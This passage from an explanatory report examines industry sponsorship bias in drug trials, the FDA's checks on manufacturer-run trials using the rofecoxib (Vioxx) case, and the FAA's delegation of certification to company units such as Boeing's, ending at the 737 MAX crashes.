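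A company can also favour its own drug through the way it designs and runs the trial. Clinical trial managers have told researchers about trials that stopped too early and about interference with how patients were enrolled or randomised. In an example Oostrom gives, each side accused the other of rigging the design. In 1996 an unsponsored review concluded that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, worked better than placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then funded a trial and concluded that the herb did not work for major depression. The Pfizer trial's investigators said that the earlier research had used inadequate doses of antidepressants. Critics replied that Pfizer's patients were so depressed that even the herb's advocates would not have expected it to help them.

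Oostrom looks for signs that sponsors tilted their trials by examining each trial's length, size, dose and dropout rate, and the patients' age, sex and initial severity. Controlling for all of these lowers the estimate only from 0.171 to 0.163. In another test, Oostrom uses the same features to predict how well each drug should have done, and finds that sponsors' choices account for about 4 per cent of the effect, with a confidence interval from minus 38 per cent to plus 45 per cent. These tests find no sign that sponsors tilted the visible features of their trials, but they cannot rule out that tilting explains a fair share of the effect.

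The remaining possible explanation is selective publication. Oostrom had results for 77 trials that never appeared in a journal, most of which came from the two reviews' searches of registers, regulators' files and company records. Among sponsored arms, an increase of one standard deviation in efficacy made publication about 15 percentage points more likely, compared with 3 points among the other arms, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding the 77 trials to the published ones cuts the sponsorship effect by 20 per cent.

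Many more trials must be missing from the sample. Oostrom checked 163 antidepressant trials publicly registered between 2006 and 2010 and found that the sample included results for only 23 per cent of them, which suggests that about four trials took place for each one in the sample. If each unpublished trial in the data represents four, the effect falls by about 50 per cent. If the whole sample is only a quarter of all trials, and the missing ones all resemble the unpublished ones in the data, the effect falls by about 90 per cent.

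The last figure is the source of the claim that publication bias explains most of the effect. Oostrom calls it a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and it counts each unpublished trial 19 times. The unpublished trials that reviewers found may differ from those nobody has found, and some registered trials probably went unpublished because too few patients enrolled, which need not favour anybody. Only the 20 per cent comes from results that Oostrom could see. The true share is probably a good deal higher, and selective publication is the best-supported of the four explanations, but the claim that it explains most of the effect depends on assumptions about trials that no one has read.

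If Oostrom is right, individual trials may be less biased than the published literature as a whole. Who decides on publication would then be the most important of the five questions about independence for these drugs, and making companies report every trial would do more good than having someone else run the trials. Rules that require companies to register trials in advance are an attempt to do this. But the regression leaves out the effect of which drugs a sponsor chooses to compare, so it cannot show that a sponsor's control over trial design is harmless in general.

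Oostrom estimates that removing the sponsorship effect would have led the FDA to approve two fewer of the 30 drugs in the sample, and would have cut prescriptions of psychiatric drugs by roughly 8 to 18 per cent. Both figures assume that the link between reported efficacy and these decisions is causal. The estimate for approvals looks too high, because the FDA also sees trials that companies never publish, whereas doctors mainly see published ones. Some evidence suggests that doctors already discount company-funded trials, though nobody knows whether they do so by the right amount.

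### How far the result carries

Oostrom's finding comes mainly from antidepressants, for which the sponsorship effect is 0.22. For antipsychotics it is 0.09 and not statistically significant. However, the antipsychotic sample is small, with 315 trial arms against 900, and the two estimates are not reliably different, so the data do not show whether sponsorship affects the results of antipsychotic trials.

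Depression is also hard to measure. A psychiatrist or psychologist observes and questions the patient and assigns a score. This leaves more room for judgement than a blood test, and hopes or expectations might influence the score if the blinding is imperfect. That could make the sponsorship effect larger in psychiatry than elsewhere. Oostrom points out that it could also be smaller, because nobody can predict very well which patients will respond to these drugs, so a sponsor would not know which ones to recruit. The data also leave out some things a sponsor might adjust, such as how closely staff monitor patients or how willing the patients are to keep taking the pills.

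The method also works worst for the newest drugs, for which patients and regulators depend most heavily on the manufacturer. Funding mostly varies after a patent expires, and Oostrom found no pair of drugs that had been tested under different funders among antidepressants without a generic version. The average trial in the sample came out in 2001.

Several recent studies in other fields have found no sponsorship effect, but all are less reassuring than they first appear. Rufato, Prado and colleagues (2026), in *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain*, examined 430 trials of painkillers after wisdom tooth removal and found no significant link between sponsorship and positive results. They concluded that sponsored and unsponsored trials gave comparably reliable evidence. But 111 of 127 sponsored trials were positive (87 per cent), against 76 of 98 unsponsored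 ones (78 per cent). Their test compared four groups at once, including 180 trials that did not report their funding. A simple test of only the sponsored and unsponsored trials gives a p-value of about 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

In the same data, 88 per cent of the sponsored trials used a placebo, compared with 58 per cent of the unsponsored ones. This may have helped the sponsored trials, because a painkiller beats a placebo more easily than it beats another painkiller. The sponsored trials were also about three times as large, which makes a real difference easier to detect. Their higher success rate might therefore have nothing to do with distorted results, and the lack of a significant gap does not show that the two groups of trials were alike.

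Guimarães and colleagues likewise found no significant link in 178 trials of hand surgery. The main outcome was favourable in 47 per cent of industry-funded trials and 37 per cent of trials with no funding. That ratio, about 1.26, is almost identical to the 1.27 in the Cochrane review, but only 32 of the trials had industry money, too few to tell such a difference from chance. Kakazu, Assis and colleagues (2025), in *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy*, found no correlation between a company's involvement and the benefit that trials reported for online insomnia treatment, but they had even less data, only 28 comparisons. Studies with company involvement tended to have weaker methods, the reverse of the usual pattern for drugs.

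In some fields, manufacturers fund so many of the trials that there are few independent ones to compare them with. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of cardiovascular trials, reports no association between industry funding and the size of the benefit. However, industry had funded 88 per cent of the trials, and the researchers acknowledged that the remaining 12 per cent might have been too few to show one.

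Larger studies avoid the problem of small samples by comparing trials within meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same treatment for the same condition. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight such studies, covering 2,725 trials. It calculated the ratio of the effects in commercially funded trials to those in other trials, where a ratio below 1 means that the commercial trials reported a larger benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.06, which is compatible with no difference.

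The overall figure combines two kinds of study, which the team had planned in advance to compare. Some of the eight studies classified trials only by whether a company paid for them, and for those the ratio was 1.06, with no sign of exaggeration. Others classified trials by whether the funder was in a position to influence them. For those the ratio was 0.88, meaning that trials at high risk of influence exaggerated the benefit by about 12 per cent on average. If this difference holds up, bias comes less from the company's money than from its control over design, data, analysis or publication, and a company could pay for trials without biasing them much if someone else ran them.

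That finding may not hold up, because eight studies are few to divide into groups, and Nejstgaard's team asked for confirmation. A larger project by many of the same people, *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues), points towards an effect of funding itself. It assembled data on 4,936 trials and gave a preliminary ratio of 0.90 for commercial funding, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.96. That figure came from the largest single dataset, about a fifth of the total, and was not the main analysis. The researchers could find no report of who had paid for 35 per cent of the trials in the whole collection.

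## What checks does a drug regulator put on manufacturer-run trials?

The FDA lets manufacturers run their own trials but tries to limit how they can use that control. It has some say before the first patient enrols, receives the full data afterwards, and can demand more research once the drug is on sale. Merck's painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) went through most of these checks between 1998 and 2004, when Merck withdrew it because it caused heart attacks and strokes. Its history is therefore a good test of what each check can do.

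### Before and during the trial

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the FDA its trial plan, or protocol, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial on safety grounds. For the main trials, the company can also ask the FDA to agree in advance to the outcome to be measured, the number of patients and the statistical analysis. Once the FDA has agreed, its reviewers are unlikely to reject the design. The agency also has a record of the planned outcome, which makes it harder for the company to switch to a more favorable one after seeing the results.

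Merck ran a trial called VIGOR to show that rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach than an older painkiller, naproxen. It planned to stop once 95 patients had a confirmed ulcer, perforation or bleed in the upper gut. Qian Li's *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, an FDA review written in 2000, explains that the agency cared more about complicated cases, so Merck agreed to wait for at least 40 of them. Because only 25 to 30 per cent of cases were complicated, Merck had to raise the total to 120. The change made the trial longer and its results more useful to the FDA, but Merck still chose the dose and the comparison drug.

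An independent data monitoring committee usually reviews a large trial's results while it runs. Its members are outside experts who can see how each group is doing while the company and the doctors remain blinded, and they can recommend stopping if the drug is clearly harmful or clearly effective. Stopping early for success is risky because an early lead is often partly luck, so the protocol requires stronger evidence for it. In Merck's VIGOR trial, the single interim analysis needed a p-value below about 0.006, compared with about 0.048 at the end. The interim result passed easily, with gut events in 20 patients on rofecoxib and 46 on naproxen, but the trial continued. If Merck had stopped it then, fewer heart attacks would have been recorded.

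These committees have an obvious weakness, which is that the sponsor normally appoints and pays them.

### Reanalysing the company's data

The FDA receives a record for every patient as well as the company's summary tables, so its statisticians can repeat the company's analysis and try others. For VIGOR, the agency asked for results the plan had not included, such as how patients with a history of heart disease had fared, and Li tested whether the differences between subgroups were statistically significant.

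Li also looked for bias in the stomach result. Only about 2 per cent of patients had a gut event, while about 30 per cent left the trial early. Among those who left because of digestive complaints, 370 had been taking naproxen and 267 rofecoxib. If some of those complaints were early ulcers, the trial would have understated the harm from naproxen, a bias against Merck's own drug. Li could not settle the point, and a note in the review says the agency was still waiting for information from the sponsor.

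Li also questioned the trial's design. Nobody had shown that naproxen was the mildest of the older painkillers, so doing better than naproxen did not prove that rofecoxib was safer than all of them. The dose was twice the approved maximum for long-term use, and the patients had rheumatoid arthritis, for which the FDA had not approved the drug. A statistician with every patient's record can correct a bad analysis but cannot determine what would have happened with a different comparison drug.

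Reanalysis also depends on the data being genuine, so the FDA inspects trial sites. Fraud can also occur outside the sponsor's own company. In June 2026, the agency warned companies about outside testing facilities that falsified drug data, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

### What pre-registration changed

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues used the FDA's files as a near-complete list of the trials behind each approval, and compared each trial with its journal article, if it had one. Turner had previously reviewed drug applications for the FDA.

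For 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2002, with 74 trials, the journals inflated the drugs' average advantage over placebo by 0.10 standard deviations. Only 11 per cent of the trials that the FDA judged negative appeared in print as negative. (These are standard deviations of patients' scores, so the figure is not comparable with Oostrom's estimate of the sponsorship effect, which uses the spread across trial arms.)

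Missing trials can also hide harm. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes a type of drug for irregular heartbeat that probably killed about 50,000 Americans a year in the 1980s. An early trial had recorded nine deaths on the drug and one on placebo, but nobody published it.

Pre-registration means recording a trial and its planned outcomes in a public register before patients enrol. It was not effectively enforced until the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents leading journals, refused to publish unregistered trials. The rule covered trials starting from 1 July 2005, and those already under way had until 13 September to register. It worked because companies use journal articles to promote their drugs.

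A 2007 US law requires companies to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Because registration doesn't show what a trial found, the law also requires them to post results within a year of finishing the main data collection.

Turner's team then examined four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 others, seven appeared as negative, two as positive, and six did not appear. The average advantage over placebo was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals. This gap of 0.05 is half the earlier figure, but the journals still overstated the benefit by about a fifth. The newer group is small and includes only antidepressants, and the comparison does not cover side effects.

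Oostrom found a similar change using a different method. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and 0.155 lower, or about 0.07, in later ones. Registered trials showed no sponsorship effect on average, although the difference between them and unregistered trials was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

Neither study shows how much of the improvement came from registration. The two rules came close together, and attitudes to openness were changing anyway. Oostrom divides trials by year of publication, and many that appeared in 2006 or 2007 must have begun before the journals' rule. The distortion clearly shrank, and it is reasonable to credit registration with part of that change, but there was no comparison group of drugs exempt from the rules.

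Enforcement of the law has been weak. Oostrom cites a 2020 estimate that fewer than half of trials complied, and the government had never imposed a fine. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science runs its own tracker because the FDA does not publish compliance figures (*Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*). The agency does send noncompliance letters to some offenders, including Duchesnay and Addex in October 2026 (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

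Journals now ask for more than a registration number. The checklist in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) says trial reports should state where to find the protocol and statistical plan, whether others can get the patient data, and what part the funder played in the design, analysis and reporting. Readers would have learned a good deal about the rofecoxib trials from an honest account of the funder's part.

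### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib blocks an enzyme involved in pain and inflammation while largely sparing a related enzyme that protects the stomach lining. Merck applied for approval in November 1998 and received it in May 1999. In June 2000 it submitted the VIGOR trial, hoping to remove the stomach warning from the label.

The trial, which randomised 8,076 patients, succeeded in showing fewer gut events on rofecoxib, with 56 patients having confirmed events against 121 on naproxen. But heart attacks occurred in 0.5 per cent of the rofecoxib group and 0.1 per cent of the naproxen group, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*. That is about 20 patients against four. A slide headed *VIGOR Serious CV thrombotic events Three Different Endpoints* shows that the risk of serious clotting events was about double on rofecoxib by all three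 measures. The doctors running the trial reported 64 patients with events on rofecoxib and 32 on naproxen, adjudicators confirmed 45 and 19, and a standard combined measure gave 35 and 18.

Merck attributed the difference to naproxen, which it said protected the heart as aspirin does. The idea had some basis, since naproxen does make blood less likely to clot, and VIGOR had no placebo group that could have ruled it out. But to explain the whole gap in heart attacks, naproxen would have had to prevent about four in every five, far more than aspirin prevents. Part of the gap might have been chance, because the naproxen group had only four heart attacks and the true ratio could have been a good deal smaller. Neither explanation showed that rofecoxib was safe, so somebody still needed to compare it with a placebo.

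Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001) began with the theory behind the drug and the stomach results, and described the trial's general safety findings as consistent with the existing label. The FDA's advisers met that February. According to the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, they heard that heart attacks were five times as common on rofecoxib among patients who were not taking aspirin but should have been because of their heart risk.

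Doctors had less information. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, notes that the data behind the approval did not appear in peer-reviewed journals until November 2000, about 18 months after the drug went on sale. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* reports that published accounts of the main trials left out some heart attacks and deaths. It also reports that Merck put pressure on some doctors who raised questions by contacting their deans, often hinting at a loss of funding. The published article on ADVANTAGE, a later Merck trial, again omitted deaths. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said afterwards that "Merck designed the trial, paid for the trial, ran the trial" and that Merck wrote the first draft.

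Outside researchers did better when they looked beyond journal articles. Researchers voiced concern in 2001. In 2002, an analysis that used unpublished VIGOR data from FDA reports found a statistically significant increase in serious clotting events, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

The label did not mention the heart findings until April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received them. Merck marketed the drug heavily during those months, as Senator Charles Grassley complained at the hearing recorded in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). David Graham, an FDA drug safety scientist, testified that the new text was not in the "Warnings" section and had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. At the time the FDA could not order a company to change a label. It had to negotiate, and its main alternative was to try to take the drug off the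 market.

Graham had also led a study of patients' records, which found that the risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high on high-dose rofecoxib, and 1.5 times as high on the low dose, as on a rival drug, Celebrex. He estimated that rofecoxib had caused nearly 28,000 such cases in the United States, or 88,000 to 139,000 using the risks from Merck's own trials. The higher range is less certain, because trial patients may take a drug for longer or shorter periods, or at different doses, than ordinary users. On the eve of the hearing, according to news reports that Grassley quoted, the FDA called Graham "a maverick who did not follow Agency protocols". Grassley replied that Graham's own supervisor had called the study excellent.

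By then, a trial called APPROVe had settled the argument. Merck ran it to test whether rofecoxib could prevent bowel polyps, and it did have a placebo group. After 18 months, heart attacks and strokes were more common on rofecoxib. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* puts the excess at 16 per 1,000 patients. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, when about two million people were taking it.

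Merck therefore ran both trials that mattered. Studies of patients' records pointed the same way, but they lacked random assignment, so critics could dispute them. No university or public agency had run a placebo-controlled trial big enough to end the dispute. This is an argument for manufacturer-run research, although Merck found the answer in a trial on bowel polyps, not one designed to study the heart.

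Because Merck controlled publication, doctors also took longer to understand what VIGOR had found. That control explains less of the delay at the FDA, which had the heart data from June 2000. The agency could not order a new label or a trial to settle the question, and it may also have lacked the will to push harder without those powers. Grassley thought its relationship with drug companies was "too cozy", and objected that the office monitoring drugs already on sale answered to the office that had approved them.

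### Duties after approval

The 2007 law gave the FDA some powers it had lacked, including the power to order label changes and safety studies for drugs already on sale. Companies must also pass on reports of side effects. These reports are a poor way to detect the harms of a drug like rofecoxib, since doctors and patients fail to report an estimated 90 per cent or more of serious reactions.

The follow-up studies matter more, and the evidence on whether companies finish them is mixed. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, reported that hundreds were behind schedule. RAPS's *Study*, an account of a July 2026 paper in JAMA Network Open, reported that companies had completed the required or promised studies for nearly nine in ten drugs, and that most of the results were public. Both reports could be right if companies usually finish the studies, but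 late. For a drug like rofecoxib, a delay of a few years would have covered most of its time on the market.

### Fees, missing trials and the choice of question

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and these now cover more than half the cost of its drug reviews. In return, the agency commits to deadlines. Critics argue that a regulator should not depend on the firms it regulates, especially when those firms help negotiate the terms every five years. Defenders reply that a company owes the fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, and that the money pays for the statisticians who do the reanalysis. The deadlines are probably a bigger problem than the money. Rofecoxib's review took six months, and the VIGOR trial finished ten months after approval. If the FDA had waited for VIGOR, it would have seen the heart attacks, but waiting as long for every drug would keep many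 good ones from patients.

The FDA generally sees the trials in an application for approval even if they are never published, which is the usual reply to complaints about unreported trials. But the FDA's access does not help a doctor choosing between two approved drugs, and a company has less reason to tell the agency about a disappointing trial that it runs later for marketing.

The hardest criticism to answer is that the sponsor chooses the question and produces the evidence that the FDA judges. The agency can influence some details of a trial, as it did with VIGOR's complicated cases, and it can refuse approval, but it rarely pays for a different trial. Prasad and Makary (2026), who were senior FDA officials at the time, acknowledged in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that critics had faulted the agency for letting companies test new drugs against treatments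 that American patients no longer used.

### The FDA since 2025

Prasad and Makary used that weakness to defend the switch to a single main trial. They wrote that if a drug does nothing, a single trial will wrongly favour it 250 times in 10,000, and two trials will both do so only about 6 times. But they argued that two trials with a bad comparison treatment are no better than one, and that reviewers with only one trial to study could examine it more closely. They also cited the cost, which they put at $30 million to $150 million per trial, and said the agency could still demand a second trial where the first was weak.

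The risk of a false positive rises with the number of trials a company runs. If it runs four trials of a useless drug, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 per cent, and the chance that at least two succeed is about 0.4 per cent. The new default therefore makes it much more important that reviewers see the failed trials and give them proper weight.

Former FDA commissioner Robert Califf said in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supporting evidence. He called the other factors in the article reasonable but wanted more detail. Former associate commissioner Peter Pitts asked whether anyone else had been consulted. Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the FDA's drug centre in 2025, said the single-trial policy and how it became public were among his reasons for leaving.

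The agency also has fewer people to check trials. It lost many staff to layoffs and early retirements in 2025, and had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Makary has resigned as commissioner, and the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him. Sara Brenner became the latest acting commissioner at the start of December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

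Interference can come from inside the regulator too. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) describes a memo in which the acting head of the drug centre wrote that his predecessor had repeatedly overruled career scientists to block Tzield without documenting the evidence. The drug was in a fast-track voucher programme that Makary had created. Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reports that the FDA seemed to have shelved the programme by November.

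In September 2025 the FDA said it would publish its rejection letters promptly, and released 89 that explained what was wrong with particular applications. An unnamed company petitioned against the policy, arguing that it could expose proprietary information, and the agency stopped releasing new letters in April 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. The FDA still publishes its reviews of drugs it approves, the files Turner's team used. When it rejects a drug, outsiders again depend mostly on what the company chooses to disclose.

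## How does an aircraft manufacturer come to approve its own work?

Unlike the FDA, the FAA lets a company's own employees judge some of the company's evidence. At Boeing, Gulfstream and other companies, certain employees check their colleagues' work against federal safety rules and approve it on the government's behalf.

### From individual designees to company units

Private individuals have examined, tested and inspected aircraft for the US government since at least 1927, according to the history in the FAA's 2005 rule. In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor, the Civil Aeronautics Administration, began appointing individuals, known as designees, to approve engineering data, inspect newly built aircraft or examine pilots. Many worked for manufacturers, but each held the appointment personally.

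The industry grew quickly in the 1950s, and the agency began to authorise whole companies. Under the first such scheme, makers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers could do certification work on their own products. In the 1960s the FAA let the engineering staff of repair stations, airlines and manufacturers approve modifications to existing aircraft. From 1978 some companies could use their own data for major repairs without FAA approval. In the 1980s organisations also took on some airworthiness certification.

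The ODA rule replaced these four schemes with one. A company no longer needed to hold an FAA certificate to qualify, and the agency could delegate any task the law allowed it to. Fourteen of the 36 people and organisations that commented opposed the rule, including United Airlines and two unions that represent FAA staff. One objector feared that the FAA would lose touch with technical detail if it supervised a company's system instead of its engineers. The FAA replied that delegation freed its staff for work more critical to safety, and that in its experience approvals by delegated organisations were as good as its own. The FAA knew this work well, but it was judging a policy it had adopted long before.

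### One design change from start to finish

Suppose a manufacturer wants to redesign the system that keeps ice off an airliner's engines. Its engineers usually start work before they talk to the FAA, although the agency encourages early discussion. In his 2019 testimony to Congress, *FAA Aviation Certification*, Daniel Elwell, then the agency's deputy head, divided the formal process into four stages.

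First, the manufacturer proposes which standards should apply, and the FAA decides. Federal rules normally require the changed parts of an aircraft, and any parts the change affects, to meet the standards in force on the date of application. But the manufacturer may use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, or that meeting the newer ones would be impractical or add little to safety. The company has an interest in using the older standards because newer ones can require more redesign and testing.

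Next the company writes a certification plan setting out how it will show that the new system meets each rule, and the FAA must agree to it. The agency also decides which findings to make itself and which to delegate to the company's ODA unit, based on how new the feature is, whether adequate standards exist, how well the unit's members understand FAA policies, and how far it trusts the company. In this example, the agency might keep the analysis of what happens if the system overheats and delegate the findings on a valve that the company has used for years.

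The company's engineers then run the tests and analyses to show that the design complies, and someone with federal authority decides whether they have succeeded. For the delegated items, that person is a member of the ODA unit, who reviews the evidence and records an official finding. The engineer who tests the valve and the engineer who accepts the test may therefore work for the same firm, but the second acts for the government, and the agency can step in at any point.

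Elwell testified that the FAA delegates about 94 per cent of the work in this stage, and that the delegated work is routine and lower in risk. The percentage measures the amount of work, so the remaining 6 per cent could include most of the danger. The claim that the delegated work is routine and lower in risk is harder to accept in full, because the FAA's 1989 review found that the agency delegated most where its own staff knew least. The agency may have changed its practice in the 30 years between the review and his testimony, but a regulator short of expertise will be tempted to delegate the work it understands least.

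The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2016) describes a change that allowed some design approvals to rest on the applicant's own showing of compliance, without anyone in the unit making a finding.

Finally, the FAA decides whether the whole design meets the standards and, if it does, issues an amended type certificate. No member of the unit may issue an approval until the FAA has made the findings it reserved for itself. Elwell said that the agency makes all the final decisions. That is true of a change like this one, but some ODA units can themselves issue supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to aircraft that already have a type certificate.

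### Who the unit's members answer to

Under the current federal rules, the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization*, the company is the "ODA holder" and the unit is a group of at least two people inside it. The company employs and pays them. An ODA administrator, normally another employee, runs the unit under a procedures manual that the FAA has approved, and the company must audit the unit periodically. An FAA management team supervises the unit. The agency may inspect the unit's records and facilities at any time and may end the authorisation for any reason. The company cannot appeal a termination to the National Transportation Safety Board.

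When a manufacturer's employees make findings for the FAA, they are, in the agency's words, "legally distinct from and act independent of the organizations that employ them". But the company still decides their pay and promotion, as it does for its other employees.

The company also picks the unit's members. This makes it harder for the FAA to judge the engineers instead of the aircraft, as Downer described, than when the agency appointed each individual designee itself. In 2005 the FAA kept a right to review companies' choices, and Boeing, Piper and an industry association complained that even this contradicted the idea of supervising a system. The FAA expected that experienced companies might one day choose without review. But under the order on ODA procedures that it revised in October 2025, the agency must approve the members selected by companies whose units work on type certificates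 and assign them FAA advisers, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

The rules against pressuring members have also become stricter. The company must make sure that no interference or conflicting duties affect a member's findings. After Congress strengthened the law in 2020, the FAA set out detailed procedures, most recently in its *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024), and carried the protections into the revised order. A company must ask every member once a year, anonymously, about unreported interference. It must pass any allegation to the FAA within two business days and normally finish investigating within 30 days. The FAA's management team reviews the result, and a separate FAA team checks that review. Supervisors at companies that make airliners can face civil penalties for interfering. The company may not forbid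 members to contact the FAA directly.

Even so, the company investigates first, and its own ODA administrator decides whether interference took place. The U.S. Code defines interference narrowly, as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as harassment or threats, or as giving a member duties that conflict with their official ones. The FAA also counts reprisals, such as a cut in pay for reporting a concern. But if a manager mentions every morning that deliveries are late, and two years later a strict engineer is not promoted, interference would be very hard to prove, and even the engineer might not be sure it took place.

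### Designs, factories and finished aircraft

News reports often use "certifying planes" for three tasks that carry quite different risks.

The FAA approves a design by issuing or amending a type certificate, and a mistake in that approval affects every aircraft of that type. Approving production means deciding that a company's factories can reliably build aircraft to the approved design, and which models they may build. A mistake in that decision can let faults into one aircraft after another until someone notices. An airworthiness certificate covers one finished aircraft. The FAA requires the unit member to inspect the aircraft, document the inspection and send the paperwork to the agency. A careless inspector could let a badly assembled aircraft into service, but the error would not affect the safety of the design.

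In July 2026, Scripps News' *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes after years of safety* (2026) reported that Boeing would take responsibility for "certifying all of its 737 Max and 787 planes". This covered only the power to issue airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, which Boeing had lost after two fatal crashes and later quality problems. The FAA still approved the designs. On 3 August it amended the type certificate to cover a new model, the 737 MAX-7, and updated the record of what Boeing may produce. It said it had done or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, the system safety assessments and the way the aircraft alerts its pilots.

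### Why the FAA delegates, and the main objection

The FAA usually begins its case for delegation with the staff it would otherwise need. In March 2019 Elwell, then acting head of the agency, told a Senate panel that without delegation it would need roughly 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion (AIN, 2019). The FAA's certification service has a little over 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other professionals, so it would have to grow to more than eight times its present size. But Elwell's estimate was for taking back all the delegated work, which is the most expensive alternative. Taking back only the findings on new or safety-critical features would cost far less. Congress could also charge manufacturers for the extra staff, as it charges drug companies for FDA reviewers.

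Specialist knowledge is a stronger reason, because people who have just designed an aircraft have tacit knowledge that money cannot quickly buy. But it does not justify letting the company choose the unit's members or be the first to investigate their complaints.

The FAA also cites its long experience in defence of delegation. Elwell pointed out that the risk of a fatal commercial accident in the United States had fallen by 94 per cent since 1997. This record shows that delegation is compatible with very safe flying, but the FAA was already delegating heavily before 1997, so delegation alone can hardly explain the improvement. The figure also leaves out accidents abroad, including the two 737 MAX crashes that had prompted the hearing.

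The main objection is that people who make official findings depend on the company for their careers. Unlike an FAA engineer, a unit member who rejects a test report may delay a project that their own managers have promised to customers. Individual designees on a manufacturer's payroll faced the same conflict before the ODA programme, but the company's larger part in choosing unit members probably made it worse.

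Nobody has measured how often this pressure changes a finding. The FAA does score its ODA holders, and slides for its *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar* (2025) reported declining performance, more FAA involvement and higher rates of non-compliance for 2024. The slides warned that a new scoring scale might explain some of the decline. Closer involvement could also have turned up faults that the agency would previously have missed. The scores are a reason to keep watching the units, but they cannot show whether members gave way to their employers or made mistakes.

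### The European version

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also lets manufacturers approve some of their own work, but by a different legal route. A company that designs airliners must hold a design organisation approval, which requires an internal system that includes independent checks of the company's demonstrations of compliance. The approval brings privileges, such as classifying changes as minor or major and approving the minor ones itself. The company's engineers sign for the company, whereas members of an ODA unit sign for the FAA. Congress moved towards the European model in 2003, when it told the FAA to create design organisation certificates with privileges similar to those of delegated organisations. Elwell told the Senate panel that EASA relied on delegation "much more than we do", though he was defending his own agency at the time. The European system makes it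 clearer whose judgement an approval rests on, but the engineers depend on their employer just as much.

### What the 2025 order added

The revised order lets organisations apply to do some of the testing and certification of pilots and mechanics, but it did not add any aircraft work to the functions that the FAA can delegate. The business aviation association NBAA (2025) welcomed the change because some charter operators wait a long time for an FAA inspector to conduct a pilot check, and it asked the FAA to delegate more low-risk work. Some commenters thought the change would reduce safety. The FAA replied that they had not supplied enough data to support this.

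According to the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), the order also replaced fixed-interval inspections of units and annual supervision records with checks throughout the year, which are more frequent where a company has unresolved problems or riskier functions. This should send inspectors where they are most needed if the FAA has good information about each company, but much of that information comes from the company itself. Units had a year to submit revised manuals, and the FAA's deadline for approving them falls around the start of 2027.

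The next expansion of delegation in aircraft design may come from outside the order. The 2025 slides listed safety analysis, human factors and cybersecurity under the heading "Expanding Delegation", as areas in which designated engineers, including members of ODA units, might receive special authority. The FAA made a point of handling or reviewing the first two itself when it approved the 737 MAX-7.

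## What did the Boeing 737 MAX show about manufacturer-led certification?

The FAA had good reason to retain the critical work on the MAX-7. On 29 October 2018 an earlier model, a 737 MAX 8 flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX 8 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157. In both accidents a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control. The FAA had certified the MAX 8 in March 2017, after delegating most of the certification plans to Boeing's ODA unit.

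### What the software did

The MAX was the latest version of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some manoeuvres when the nose was high. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could lower the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small adjustable wing at the tail.

MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, the software would push the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. Pilots could stop MCAS with two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser.

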